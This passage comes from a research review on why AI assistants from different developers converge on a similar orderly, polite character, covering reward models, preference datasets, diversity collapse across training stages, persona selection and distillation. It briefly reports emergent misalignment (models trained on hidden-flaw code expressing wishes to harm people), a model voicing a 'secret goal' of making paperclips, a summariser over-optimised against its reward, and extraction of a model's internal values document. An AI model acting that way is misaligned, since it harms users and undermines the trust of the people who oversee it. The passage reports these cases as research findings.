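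These results fit poorly with the strong form of the explanation, in which the base model makes no difference. Two developers with identical preference data could still end up with different rewards because they started from different base models. The researchers also tracked only two groups of words, and removing many such differences at once might take far more data.

Inheritance also makes it harder to interpret agreement between reward models. If two companies' base models learned similar values from similar text, their reward models could agree even if the companies' raters didn't. That agreement would support the pretraining explanation. Suppose a reward model adds $\lambda \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)$, inherited from its own base model, to the score it learned from raters. This works like the typicality bonus, with λ in place of α, so it could break ties in favour of typical text even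 if raters had no such preference. But each reward model would favour text typical of its own base model, so different developers' ties would break the same way only if their base models were alike. Christian and colleagues didn't estimate λ, and their evidence comes from one-word answers, which can show which values a reward model favours but not whether it scores a dry expert above a chatty one.

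### Human taste or shared data?

Public reward models often learn from overlapping preference data. For example, RLHFlow's collection of 700,000 comparisons combines at least eight earlier datasets, including Anthropic's HH-RLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. Skywork's collection includes HelpSteer2 and several other datasets. INF-ORM-70B, one of Ghazaryan and Dönmez's five main reward models, learned from data derived from Skywork's. The four reward models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment used different base models but the same version of the Skywork data, so their agreement can't show that four groups of raters would agree.

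Some of these preferences came from language models rather than people. UltraFeedback contains about 64,000 prompts, each with four responses written by language models and judged by GPT-4. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-4 had similar formatting preferences to people, though usually stronger ones, and that it also favoured emojis and links, which people did not. A developer who trains on GPT-4's judgements therefore adopts some of GPT-4's own preferences along with any human preferences they reflect.

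If two companies both used one small, lopsided dataset, their reward models could end up with the same preference even if all their other data differed. In another experiment, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues removed every response with a list from UltraFeedback and trained a reward model on the rest. It chose lists 51 per cent of the time. When they added comparisons in which the version with a list always won, amounting to 0.7 per cent of the data, or at most about 500 comparisons, the reward model chose lists 77.5 per cent of the time.

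Human taste probably explains some of the agreement about structured answers. On LMSYS Arena, a website where people compare answers from more than 70 models, the preferred answers were longer on average and more often contained bold text and lists. Raters recruited separately by Bharadwaj and colleagues also preferred structured answers. Neither group's preferences depended on GPT-4's judgements.

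But both groups could only choose between answers that language models had written. Fein and colleagues note that text from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families is common in widely used preference datasets. If a dataset contains no answers in the voice of a gruff mechanic or a witty expert, a reward model can't learn from it how much people would like them. Its scores for such answers would depend on what it had learned from other comparisons and inherited from its base model. Reward models could then all favour the orderly assistant because their data contained no good alternative.

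This evidence also leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the companies that matter most to the question. They don't let outside researchers inspect the reward models behind their main assistants, and their data and methods are largely secret. Fein and colleagues couldn't test whether public reward models favour the writing of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, because their method needs the probabilities that a model assigns to text.

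The nearest substitute for comparing the companies' reward models is to have their assistants judge responses, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models preferred the more sycophantic answer about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people, and were also too favourable to vague answers. The three companies' models may therefore share preferences that most people don't have. But these are finished assistants, so their common preferences could be a result of their shared character rather than its cause.

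The premise that different developers reward the same things therefore remains untested for some of the most widely used assistants. The companies could test it without releasing their reward models by scoring the same set of responses, written in a variety of voices, and publishing how each reward model ranked them.

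## Does the narrowing begin before any reward is applied?

Even if different developers' reward models agreed perfectly, they might have little influence on a model's character if that character was already settled before reward training began. Most assistants first go through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they learn to imitate example responses. If a model is already narrow after SFT, or if its base model already leaned towards the same responses, we may be wrongly attributing the narrowing to reward. This is the strongest empirical challenge to the selection explanation.

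### A mistaken diagnosis

In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), the pseudonymous researcher janus compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a version trained to follow instructions. When janus asked "Are bugs real?", the base model gave a wide range of replies. Text-davinci-002 kept replying that there was no one answer, and it often gave the next word a probability above 99 per cent. If janus changed a sentence halfway through, the model usually returned to the same ending, which said that each individual must decide whether bugs are real. janus called these endings "attractors" and found none like them in the base model.

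The effect was more than a loss of randomness. Raising the model's randomness setting to 1.4 made little difference. At 1.9, the replies stayed close to the usual template at first but soon turned into nonsense. The model's most likely answers also changed. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, the base model spread its guesses fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. Text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97, and its ranking of the numbers seemed unrelated to the base model's.

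janus blamed RLHF, and the original title ended with "due to RLHF". But OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on this model. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus described discussing the model's behaviour with dozens of people for months without anyone correcting the mistake. A commenter there summarised OpenAI's own account of the method, which was SFT on responses that people had written and on model responses that raters had scored 7 out of 7. OpenAI used RLHF only for the next version, text-davinci-003.

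So a model can collapse without RLHF. janus still thought that RLHF could have the same effect, and pointed to an OpenAI summariser that had been trained too hard against its reward model. Its summaries all followed one template, with misspellings such as "postponees". But *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports that text-davinci-002 showed more collapse than RLHF models did, and that some RLHF models were less predictable than base models.

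Other early work did find that preference training reduces variety. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) describes a 2023 comparison by Kirk and others, in which SFT models gave more varied responses, while RLHF models did better on unfamiliar tasks. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) reviews this study and later ones, and concludes that preference training consistently produces less variety than SFT in both wording and ideas.

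Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested whether small models could imitate a varied group of 150 people. Each simulated person named the colour they associated with words such as "chalk", and answered twice so that the researchers could check whether answers varied more between people than within one person. The researchers also tested judgements about which animals or politicians were most alike. Models with preference training generally showed less diversity than their counterparts without it, and no model came close to the diversity of real people. But in one of the five pairs the counterpart was a base model, so SFT may account for part of the gap in that pair.

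Most of these comparisons start from an SFT model. They suggest that preference training narrows a model further, but they can't show how much SFT had already narrowed it.

### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured diversity from the base model onwards. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy from every stage of three training routes:

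- The Think route teaches the model to reason at length before it answers. Its SFT data consist of about 2.3 million examples from two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
- The Instruct route teaches it to answer directly, using about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models.
- The RL-Zero route skips SFT and DPO, and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

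The first two routes apply SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. The researchers sampled 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, maths problems, stories and questions about contested values, and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table shows the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

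| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues describe the Think route as collapsing at SFT and the Instruct route as collapsing at DPO. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after that model's own SFT, when only 38 per cent of the base model's diversity was left. Training on the broader Instruct examples raised this to 62 per cent, and DPO then cut it to 39 per cent, so DPO was the main stage that narrowed the Instruct model. Measured from the base model, Instruct loses more diversity at SFT than at DPO, but that loss includes the narrowing from Think's SFT.

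SFT therefore doesn't narrow every model. Its effect seems to depend on how varied the examples are, though the Instruct model may have recovered partly because it was retrained from a model that had already collapsed. The order of the stages also matters. DPO removed more than a third of the Instruct model's remaining diversity but only about a tenth of Think's, possibly because SFT had left so little diversity in Think. A small loss at DPO therefore doesn't show that preference training has a weak effect.

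The RL-Zero result is the most striking because it shows that reinforcement learning can leave a model's variety almost intact. But it's a poor test of the selection explanation, since these models weren't trained to please raters across the whole range of tasks. Their rewards targeted areas such as maths, code and following instructions, and none targeted creative writing.

The RL-Zero models also changed much less. On school maths problems, they answered 49 to 61 per cent correctly at the first attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for Think. When a language model compared stories with the base model's, it chose the RL-Zero models' stories about half the time, and Think's and Instruct's more than 97 per cent of the time. A model that has hardly improved on its base model might be expected to keep most of the base model's variety.

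Where the reward did favour one kind of answer, it could narrow a model sharply. On the same maths problems, the reinforcement learning stage removed 37 per cent of the base model's diversity from the Instruct model. This fits the mathematical account of collapse, in which training concentrates a model only on responses that receive a higher reward.

Some of the lost diversity came from wrong answers and was not worth keeping. When the researchers compared only correct answers, 38 per cent of the fall remained on one programming test and 83 per cent remained on a test of following precise instructions. In story writing, which had no wrong answers to remove, 16 stories from the base model contained the equivalent of about 6.9 distinct ones, while 16 from either finished assistant contained about 2.6. Think's stories used a greater variety of phrases than the base model's, so a reader could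 easily miss their underlying similarity.

The questions about contested values come closest to testing character. Think lost 78 per cent of its diversity on one set of these questions, but its answers still contradicted one another more than they agreed. Instruct's answers did not, which suggests that its positions had narrowed as well as its phrasing. The researchers couldn't tell whether Think's contradictions reflected a range of views or confusion.

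### Metaphors that were already there

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that SFT mainly reveals and strengthens preferences the base model already had. They first tested two sizes each of Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 on the 100 open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind*. After SFT, the average similarity between a model's responses was above 0.7 for most requests. DPO and reinforcement learning raised it only modestly, and the requests that produced the most repetition after SFT generally still did at the end of training.

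This shows that repetition is common before any preference training, but the figures may understate the effect of the later stages. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even answers with different ideas typically had a similarity of about 0.7. When responses are already very similar, a small further rise in similarity can also remove much of the remaining variety. In Zhang and colleagues' test of poems, DPO roughly halved the diversity Tulu 3 had left after SFT.

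This first experiment didn't include base models, so it couldn't show whether SFT had created the repetition or revealed it. To find out, Fortier and colleagues trained the base model of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors of the form "[topic] is a [image]". They kept five topics out of the training data: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. When they asked the trained model for 100 metaphors about each topic, one image was clearly the most common for every topic except hope. None of these images had appeared in the 30 training metaphors, so the preferences probably came from pretraining.

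Next, they added one metaphor about each topic to the training data. When the added metaphor used the model's most common image for the topic, that image appeared in 48 to 92 per cent of responses. When it used the sixth most common image, the figure was 1 to 12 per cent. They also added implausible food metaphors, such as comparing time to a sandwich, but the model did not use them. It still compared time to a river in 48 per cent of its responses.

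The researchers conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but can't introduce it. Their own follow-up contradicts the second half of this claim, because the model did learn the implausible metaphor about time when they repeated it five to seven times, still less than 1 per cent of a training set of about 1,000 examples. An assistant's manner would usually be far more common in SFT data, since almost every example could be polite and orderly. The experiment shows that one odd example has little effect, but a developer who wanted an unusual character could supply thousands.

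Finally, the researchers tested three base models without any further training. When the prompt was "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", Llama compared time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same prompt, as if an assistant were about to reply, all three models became much more repetitive. The table shows each model's most common image under this second prompt and how often it appeared.

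| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river (87%) | thief (85%) | thief (76%) |
| Nostalgia | time machine (30%) | blanket (31%) | ghost (16%) |
| Doubt | shadow (51%) | shadow (30%) | shadow (37%) |
| Language | bridge (21%) | bridge (56%) | bridge (43%) |
| Hope | light (33%) | candle (29%) | lighthouse (34%) |

This is good evidence for part of the pretraining explanation. Base models from three developers used the same image for doubt and for language, and closely related images for hope, before anyone had trained them to act as assistants. A cheerful opening was enough to bring out these tendencies.

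But the researchers had to supply the opening "Sure! Happy to help.", so the experiment doesn't show that base models favour the assistant persona. Their responses were more varied with the plain prompt. The narrowing may not depend on an assistant persona, because three familiar metaphors, including "Life is a journey", had a similar though weaker effect. The opening may work partly as a cue for conventional writing. A recent base model may also associate it with assistant replies in its web training data, in which case earlier assistants are part of the cause.

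The results for time also suggest that post-training does more than reveal a base model's first choice. Two of the three base models preferred to compare time to a thief, yet Schaeffer and colleagues found that about nine in ten metaphors from 43 models compared it to a river. Fortier and colleagues likewise found that a base model's most common image didn't always remain so after post-training. They suggest that a base model holds several strong associations, and that different prompts or SFT data bring out different ones. janus's random-number results fit this explanation less well, because the trained model's preferences seemed largely new.

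The experiments on the source of convergence all used metaphors on five topics and models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the SFT experiments used a single base model. The researchers didn't examine the pretraining data, although a preliminary check suggested that a phrase's frequency alone couldn't predict which image a model would use most. Shared images are also weak evidence of a shared character, so a different method is needed to find out whether base models already contain the assistant's character.

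### The assistant's place among other characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues looked for that character in the internal activity of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They gave each model 275 roles to play, such as editor, jester and ghost. Each model answered 240 questions in every role under each of five instructions, which produced 1,200 responses per role. Another model checked whether the responses stayed in character, and the researchers discarded those that didn't.

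As a model writes, each of its layers represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers from a middle layer over all of a role's responses to get a role vector, which represents how the model plays that role. They then looked for the direction along which the role vectors differed most.

In all three models, that direction ran from fantastical or bohemian characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The roles fell in nearly the same order along it, with correlations above 0.92 between every pair of models. Prompting all three with the same roles and questions probably made them look somewhat more alike, but the agreement is still very high.

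They had left the default assistant out of this calculation. When they added it, it landed almost at the professional end, only 3 per cent of the way in from the most extreme role. Along the other main directions, it was closer to the middle. The Assistant Axis itself is the difference between two averages:

$$a = h_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k$$

Here $h_{\text{default}}$ is the model's average activity when it answers as itself, $v_k$ is the vector for role $k$, and $K$ is the number of roles that the model fully played. The table shows some of the roles and traits whose vectors were most similar to each default assistant.

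| Model | Similar roles | Similar traits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | generalist, witness, specialist | calm, methodical, structuralist |
| Qwen 3 32B | interpreter, generalist, facilitator | pensive, educational, meticulous |
| Llama 3.3 70B | generalist, interpreter, synthesizer | strategic, patient, diplomatic |

The three developers' assistants therefore occupy much the same place among the roles but differ in temperament. Gemma's assistant is the most systematic, Qwen's is like a teacher, and Llama's is the most socially skilled. The trait tests showed a similar pattern, in which models shared broad priorities but differed in other respects.

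To test whether the axis came from pretraining, the researchers ran the responses that the finished Gemma had written in each role through Gemma's base model. The main directions in the two models were nearly identical. This shows that the base model distinguished the characters in much the same way, but not that it would have produced responses as any of them on its own.

The researchers also tested more directly where the assistant's character comes from. They took the axis from finished assistants and added it to the internal activity of two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, while the models completed sentences such as "My job is to". Pushing the models towards the assistant end made their completions describe more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The models more often completed "I would describe myself as" with words such as "friendly" and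 "helpful". Gemma's characters also became less outgoing and less anxious, and Llama's became less creative and curious.

These base models linked helpfulness with professional work even though they had not been trained as assistants. In Llama, the same direction also led away from creativity. If other base models have similar links, rewarding helpfulness could make an assistant less playful even if the developer never penalises play. The researchers conclude that the assistant mainly inherits the traits of helpful human characters and that post-training adds others, such as being an AI.

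This evidence supports only the weaker of two versions of the pretraining explanation. The weaker version is that base models contain a ready-made helpful professional that post-training can pick out, while the stronger is that they are already more likely to produce that character than others. The steering experiment shows that such a persona exists but doesn't measure its starting weight $p(k)$. The stronger version would need evidence that base models drift towards this persona when nothing in the prompt points to it. The study also compares base models only with finished assistants, so we can't tell from it whether SFT or reward moved the default to the professional end.

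*Many Are My Names* found that the features that bring out the assistant's behaviour, which Gemma's role-play personas partly kept, were absent by the middle layers when the model wrote stories about characters. So the assistant seems to be tied to replying to someone, which post-training teaches, and isn't simply part of every character a model can write. But the study didn't compare stages of training, so it doesn't show when this tie formed.

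### Training as evidence about who is speaking

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues describes how post-training could select such a character, which they call the Assistant, from those a model learned in pretraining. In their account, each training example serves as evidence about the Assistant, and training makes the Assistant more like a character who would give the response in that example.

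In its strictest form, this means that fine-tuning works like updating a belief. If one persona gives all the responses, then after $n$ examples the weight of persona $k$ would be

$$p_n(k) \propto p(k) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_k(y_i|x_i)$$

where $\pi_k(y_i|x_i)$ is the probability that the persona would give example response $y_i$ to prompt $x_i$. Suppose a base model responds as an orderly expert 1 per cent of the time and as a comedian the other 99 per cent, and that each example is twice as likely to come from the expert. After ten examples, the odds in favour of the expert have risen by a factor of $2^{10}$, or 1,024. The expert now has about 91 per cent of the weight, though no reward has been involved.

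SFT could therefore produce a settled persona after a few consistent examples, even if the base model rarely used that persona. This supports the weaker version of the pretraining explanation, which only requires the persona to exist in the base model, but it weakens the stronger version, because the base model's initial preference matters less as examples accumulate.

The calculation assumes that a single persona must account for every example. If the model can treat each response as coming from a different persona, SFT teaches it the mixture in the data, and a dataset with 60 per cent of responses from experts and 40 per cent from comedians would produce roughly that mixture. The Olmo results seem closer to the second case, since broader SFT data led to broader output, but they concern the content of responses, not personas.

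The best evidence for the persona selection model comes from surprising side effects of narrow training. Researchers have trained models to write code with hidden security flaws, and in unrelated conversations the models then expressed a desire to harm people. The code doesn't teach this desire directly, but someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. Training on the same code didn't have this effect when the user's request asked for insecure code, presumably because writing it no longer implied anything bad about the person. Similarly, training on a few thousand courteous answers could teach a model many other traits of the kind of person who would write them.

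Some of an assistant's traits also look too odd for any developer to have rewarded. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its "secret goal", the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from stories about dangerous AI. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon. These examples suggest that models pick up traits from characters in their pretraining text, but panic doesn't fit the calm, orderly character that assistants share. Pretraining supplies many kinds of character, so it doesn't by itself explain why users usually meet the calm one.

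Marks and colleagues doubt the strictest form of their account. In one test, they wrote a user's message that promised a pleasant task if a coin landed heads and a harmful one if it landed tails, and had models continue the message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent, while in similar tests its base model typically gave each about equal probability. The assistant's preferences had spread to text that the user was supposed to be writing, which shouldn't happen if training only changes the model's picture of the Assistant. They also warn that representations from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret, which would bias the evidence towards their account.

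Even if the persona selection model is correct, it is compatible with both the selection and pretraining explanations. It explains how examples or rewards could pick out a whole character, but not why different developers' examples would all pick out the same one.

### Selection before the reward model

A defender of the selection explanation can reply that SFT examples were themselves selected. The clearest case is text-davinci-002, which never went through RLHF but learned from responses that raters had given the highest possible score. A commenter on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* reported asking Jan Leike which models had written those responses. Leike replied that it was a mix of previously trained models, with "probably very few samples from base models if any". The commenter suggested that if RLHF models had written them, SFT might only have "cloned" attractors that RLHF had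 already created. Leike hadn't said how the earlier models were trained, so this is a guess.

There is also a mathematical link. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) cites work by Qin and Springenberg, who interpret SFT as maximising a loose lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. For responses that raters have filtered, the reason is fairly simple. Let $q$ be the model that wrote the responses, and let $R(y)$ be 1 if response $y$ got the top score and 0 otherwise. Because any positive number $u$ is at least $1 + \log u$, the average reward of a new model $\pi$ satisfies

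$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}R(y)\right] \geq \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[R(y)\left(1 + \log\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}\right)\right]$$

On the right-hand side, training can change only the average of $R(y)\log \pi(y)$, which measures how likely the top-rated responses are under the new model. SFT on those responses maximises this average, so it raises a lower bound on the average reward, though the bound gets looser as the new model moves away from $q$.

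If training succeeds fully, each persona's weight is multiplied by the share of its responses that pass the filter. For example, if raters give top marks to 30 per cent of an orderly expert's responses and 10 per cent of a comedian's, the expert's odds over the comedian triple. RLHF with a small β can multiply the odds by thousands. But if a developer filters the new model's responses and trains again, and the pass rates stay the same, the odds rise to 9 times their original level after two rounds and 27 times after three. Models could therefore become narrow without RLHF if, over several generations, each learns from its predecessor's best responses.

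The reply also weakens the newer evidence. Olmo 3's SFT examples came largely from other developers' post-trained models, so Think's collapse at SFT may partly reproduce narrowing that reward had already caused in those models. Fortier and colleagues used Tulu 3's reward model to choose which version of each trained model to keep, so even their SFT experiments involved some selection by reward, though probably too little to explain the results.

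If SFT passes on a character that reward created in another company's model, reward still explains where the character came from, but the second developer has copied it. This contradicts the selection explanation's premise that the result doesn't depend on copying. Selection by a developer's own raters avoids this problem. But when contractors write examples following a developer's guidelines, the character may come from those guidelines rather than from what raters like.

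The reply becomes untestable if "selection" can mean any choice made for the sake of helpfulness, because every stage of training would then count as involving selection. Every SFT dataset involves such choices, and a defender could even say that base models narrow after "Sure! Happy to help." because people had already favoured helpful writing when they decided what to publish on the web.

A defender of the view that helpfulness ratings select the assistant's character has to say in advance which ratings did the selecting and what would happen without them. For example, researchers could ask people to answer requests however they liked, then train one copy of a base model on a random sample of the answers and a second copy on the same number of answers chosen for their high helpfulness ratings. If ratings select the character, the second model should be noticeably more orderly and careful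 than the first. If both turned out equally orderly, the ratings would have had little effect.

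## Could developers have copied the character instead?

A developer can give its assistant a character without using ratings, either by adopting another company's description of one or by training on another assistant's answers. Either method could make assistants alike even if raters at different companies had quite different tastes. But there must still be an original character to copy, and we know roughly where this one came from.

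### How the role spread

People were asking language models to play a helpful AI before any company sold one. AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on OpenAI's GPT-2, let players write their own scenarios. By 2020, one popular kind of scenario opened with a conversation between a human and a friendly, very helpful AI.

In 2021, Askell and others at Anthropic used the same trick for research. They gave a base model a long prompt made up of invented conversations between people and an AI assistant. The prompt's introduction described the assistant as polite, honest, emotionally aware, and humble but knowledgeable. The researchers summed up their aim as "helpful, honest, and harmless". According to *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026), the persona was meant to give the base model a stable target.

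Next, they trained the model to behave as if the prompt were always there. If $C$ is the prompt, $p_0$ the original model and $p_\theta$ the new one, this kind of training minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(p_0(y \mid C, x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y \mid x)\right)$$

which is zero when the new model responds without the prompt exactly as the original did with it. This step needs no ratings. A developer can therefore give a model a polite and careful character just by describing one, and the 2021 description already contained several of the traits that assistants now share.

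Ouyang and colleagues adopted the same aims for InstructGPT at OpenAI, with truthfulness in place of honesty. Their guidelines defined each aim and told raters, in borderline cases, to ask which response they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help. So raters weren't free to reward whatever they enjoyed. Someone who loved a jokey answer to a tax question still had a reason to mark it down, because few people want jokes from customer service.

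This instruction makes recipe copying harder to distinguish from selection. Suppose raters would split evenly between a dry answer and a witty one without the guidelines, but 60 per cent choose the dry one with them. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, RLHF at β = 0.1 would then make it give the dry one 98 per cent of the time. Training on the reward would cause the narrowing, but the guidelines would determine which answer it favoured. Another developer that borrowed the guidelines would get the same result from its own raters.

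The two companies also had people in common. Askell was lead author on Anthropic's 2021 paper and is also listed as an author on the InstructGPT paper for her earlier work at OpenAI.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. For its supervised fine-tuning data, human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the AI assistant, so they acted out the role before anyone ranked a response. DeepMind and Meta described their assistants in similar terms to each other. DeepMind wanted its 2022 chatbot Sparrow to be helpful, correct and harmless, and the default instructions Meta published with Llama 2 in 2023 described a helpful, respectful and honest assistant.

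Companies can use similar words without copying each other. Ouyang and colleagues credit Askell and others, so they clearly drew on that earlier work. But almost any company would want its product to be useful and not to hurt people, and several could have arrived at those goals separately.

Matching detailed specifications would be much better evidence of copying, because two companies are unlikely to write the same long document by chance. But developers have only recently begun to publish detailed specifications. In late 2025, as Willison (2026) recounts, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its own values, and Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used the document in training. Anthropic then published Claude's full constitution, which runs to more than 35,000 tokens, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, so other developers are now free to copy Claude's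 character in detail. However, the constitution came out years after assistants had begun to sound alike, so it can't explain how the likeness arose.

### A character with a job and no biography

The essay *the void* (2025), by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist, argues that the assistant is an invented role that its inventors left mostly blank. A base model can draw on a great deal of earlier text for most kinds of writer. But when researchers first asked a model to write the lines of a helpful AI assistant, none existed, so the model had no record of how one talked.

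The description developers supplied didn't fill this gap. As *The Assistant's Ideal Self* points out, the character had a job description but no biography, no memory from one conversation to the next and no settled account of what it was. The model had to make up the rest from what it had read about AI. In support, the paper cites Templeton and others, who looked at Claude 3 Sonnet's internal activity when someone asked it about itself and found active features for robots, consciousness, moral agency and entrapment.

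Later models had more evidence of what an AI assistant is like, because people had posted ChatGPT's answers and discussed its behavior across the web. A new model could learn from this material, and its own answers would become material for the next one. In a comment on his essay, nostalgebraist wrote that most, and perhaps all, of the noticeable qualities of today's assistants were either chosen by people early on, "perhaps thoughtlessly", or produced by models as they filled in details that nobody had specified.

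He had held a version of this view since at least January 2023, when Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators* reported that he saw ChatGPT as a model simulating a character called the Helpful, Harmless, and Honest Assistant. The idea has since become influential, and Marks and colleagues list *the void* among the earlier discussions behind their persona selection model.

If nostalgebraist is right, the shared character is partly a historical accident. If the first researchers had asked for a gruff mechanic who was good with computers, assistants might now be gruff. But the essay also fits the pretraining explanation, because models that fill the same gap with the same books and websites could produce similar characters without being trained on one another's output. The gap may also have been smaller than nostalgebraist suggests, since there was already plenty of text by helpful human professionals.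 When Lu, Gallagher and colleagues pushed base models towards the assistant end of their axis, the models described more therapists and consultants.

Developers could also have arrived at the short description independently. A commenter on *the void* suggests that AI companies keep to a sparse list of aims because they don't feel entitled to design a whole person. They will rule out obviously bad behaviour, but hesitate over whose values and tastes should fill in the rest. If that is right, any cautious company would write much the same list, and similar lists would be weak evidence of copying.

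People also disagree about how much pretraining text matters once post-training begins. Another commenter, evhub, imagines a model with only two possible personas, one good and one bad. evhub argues that more discussion of dangerous AI in the pretraining text might shift their relative weights by a couple of bits, but that post-training applies many orders of magnitude more pressure.

Each bit doubles the odds of one persona over the other, so two bits would quadruple them. A dozen consistent training examples could easily outweigh that. By this reasoning, a developer who wanted a different character could overcome the influence of ChatGPT's transcripts.

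A reply to evhub points out that many different characters would give acceptable answers throughout training. If two personas are equally likely to give every example response, the examples don't change their odds, and the fourfold advantage from pretraining remains however long training lasts. Inherited text should therefore have the most influence on traits that training rarely tests, such as what an assistant says about its own nature. It should have much less influence on how orderly and polite the assistant is, because nearly every training example bears on those traits. This makes *the void* more convincing about the assistant's inner life than about the manner that users notice most.

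### Training on another assistant's answers

In deliberate distillation, a developer collects a teacher model's responses and trains a student model to imitate them. If the teacher gives response $y$ with probability $q(y|x)$, the training loss splits into two parts:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[\log \pi(y|x)] = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi) + H(q)$$

Here $H(q)$ measures the variety of the teacher's responses, which the student can't change. The loss is lowest when the student $\pi$ matches the teacher exactly. Training treats the teacher's correct arithmetic and its frequent use of headings alike, so a developer who only wants the arithmetic will get the headings too unless the developer edits them out. The student would acquire the teacher's manner whether that manner came from ratings, a written description or chance.

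Distillation can be cheap. In 2023, Stanford researchers made an assistant called Alpaca by training one of Meta's Llama models on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. The examples cost less than $500. Larger projects also use distillation, and much of Olmo 3's SFT data came from other developers' models.

A developer can also copy another assistant by accident, because web text used for pretraining now contains many assistant answers. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a short commentary, argues that researchers and companies have used ChatGPT so widely to write, rate and revise text that even models without RLHF imitate it. This is plausible, but the commentary offers no measurements. It also notes that early Claude models had a personality much like ChatGPT's, although their outputs seemed less unpleasant to read.

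### Models that claim to be someone else

An assistant that says another company made it has probably learned something from text by or about that company's models. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to provoke such claims in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*. An automated tool rewrote 50 starting prompts until they got past a model's official account of itself. GPT-4o mini then judged whether each reply contradicted the facts, for example by claiming to be Claude when the model came from another company.

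GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 made the most slips, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao made almost none. DeepSeek-V3 scored 25 per cent on a strict measure that counted only replies in which a model falsely identified itself as another known model or company. Its score fell to 7 per cent on a stricter measure that also excluded prompts containing identity-related words, so some of the slips may have come from the model following a suggestion in the prompt.

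Lee and colleagues also checked samples by hand. On their loosest measure, 10 to 22 per cent of the slips in these samples were false alarms, compared with at most 4 per cent on the strict measure.

Their most informative comparison was between base models and the assistants developers made from them. The table shows scores on the strict measure.

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.8% | 0.1% |
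| Qwen2.5 14B | 17.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.8% | 8.2% |

The researchers' conclusion that base models show a higher degree of distillation is misleadingly worded, because these models hadn't yet gone through the stage at which developers usually distil. The slips more likely came from text by or about other assistants in the pretraining data. They also don't show that a base model has picked up another assistant's manner. A base model has no settled identity, so if someone asks which AI it is, the name of a famous one is a good guess, and it could learn that from news articles about ChatGPT alone.

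The post-trained figures are just as hard to interpret. Qwen's developers removed nearly every slip, presumably by teaching the model its own name, but a model can still keep its old manner after learning a new name. A low score may therefore mean that a developer didn't distil, or only that it removed the slips afterwards. This uncertainty applies to Claude and Doubao as well.

Lee and colleagues measured manner more directly by comparing models' responses with GPT-4o's on general questions, maths problems and prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. A judge rated how similar the responses were in style, logic and content on a scale of 1 to 5.

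| Model | Similarity to GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.10 |
| Qwen-Max | 4.17 |
| Earlier version of GPT-4o | 4.24 |

Qwen-Max was nearly as close to GPT-4o as an earlier version of GPT-4o was. Distillation could easily produce this result. But Claude, which made almost no identity slips, scored only 0.43 points lower than Qwen-Max and still well above the middle of the scale. Distillation might explain why some models are especially close to GPT-4o, while something else might explain why all of them are fairly close.

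Much of that similarity between models may just reflect competence, since two correct solutions to a maths problem will share most of their logic and content. Lee and colleagues confirmed that their similarity score rises when a small Qwen model trains on GPT-4o's answers to the test prompts, but they didn't check whether the Qwen model also became more similar to models that weren't involved in its training.

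### A test with a known teacher

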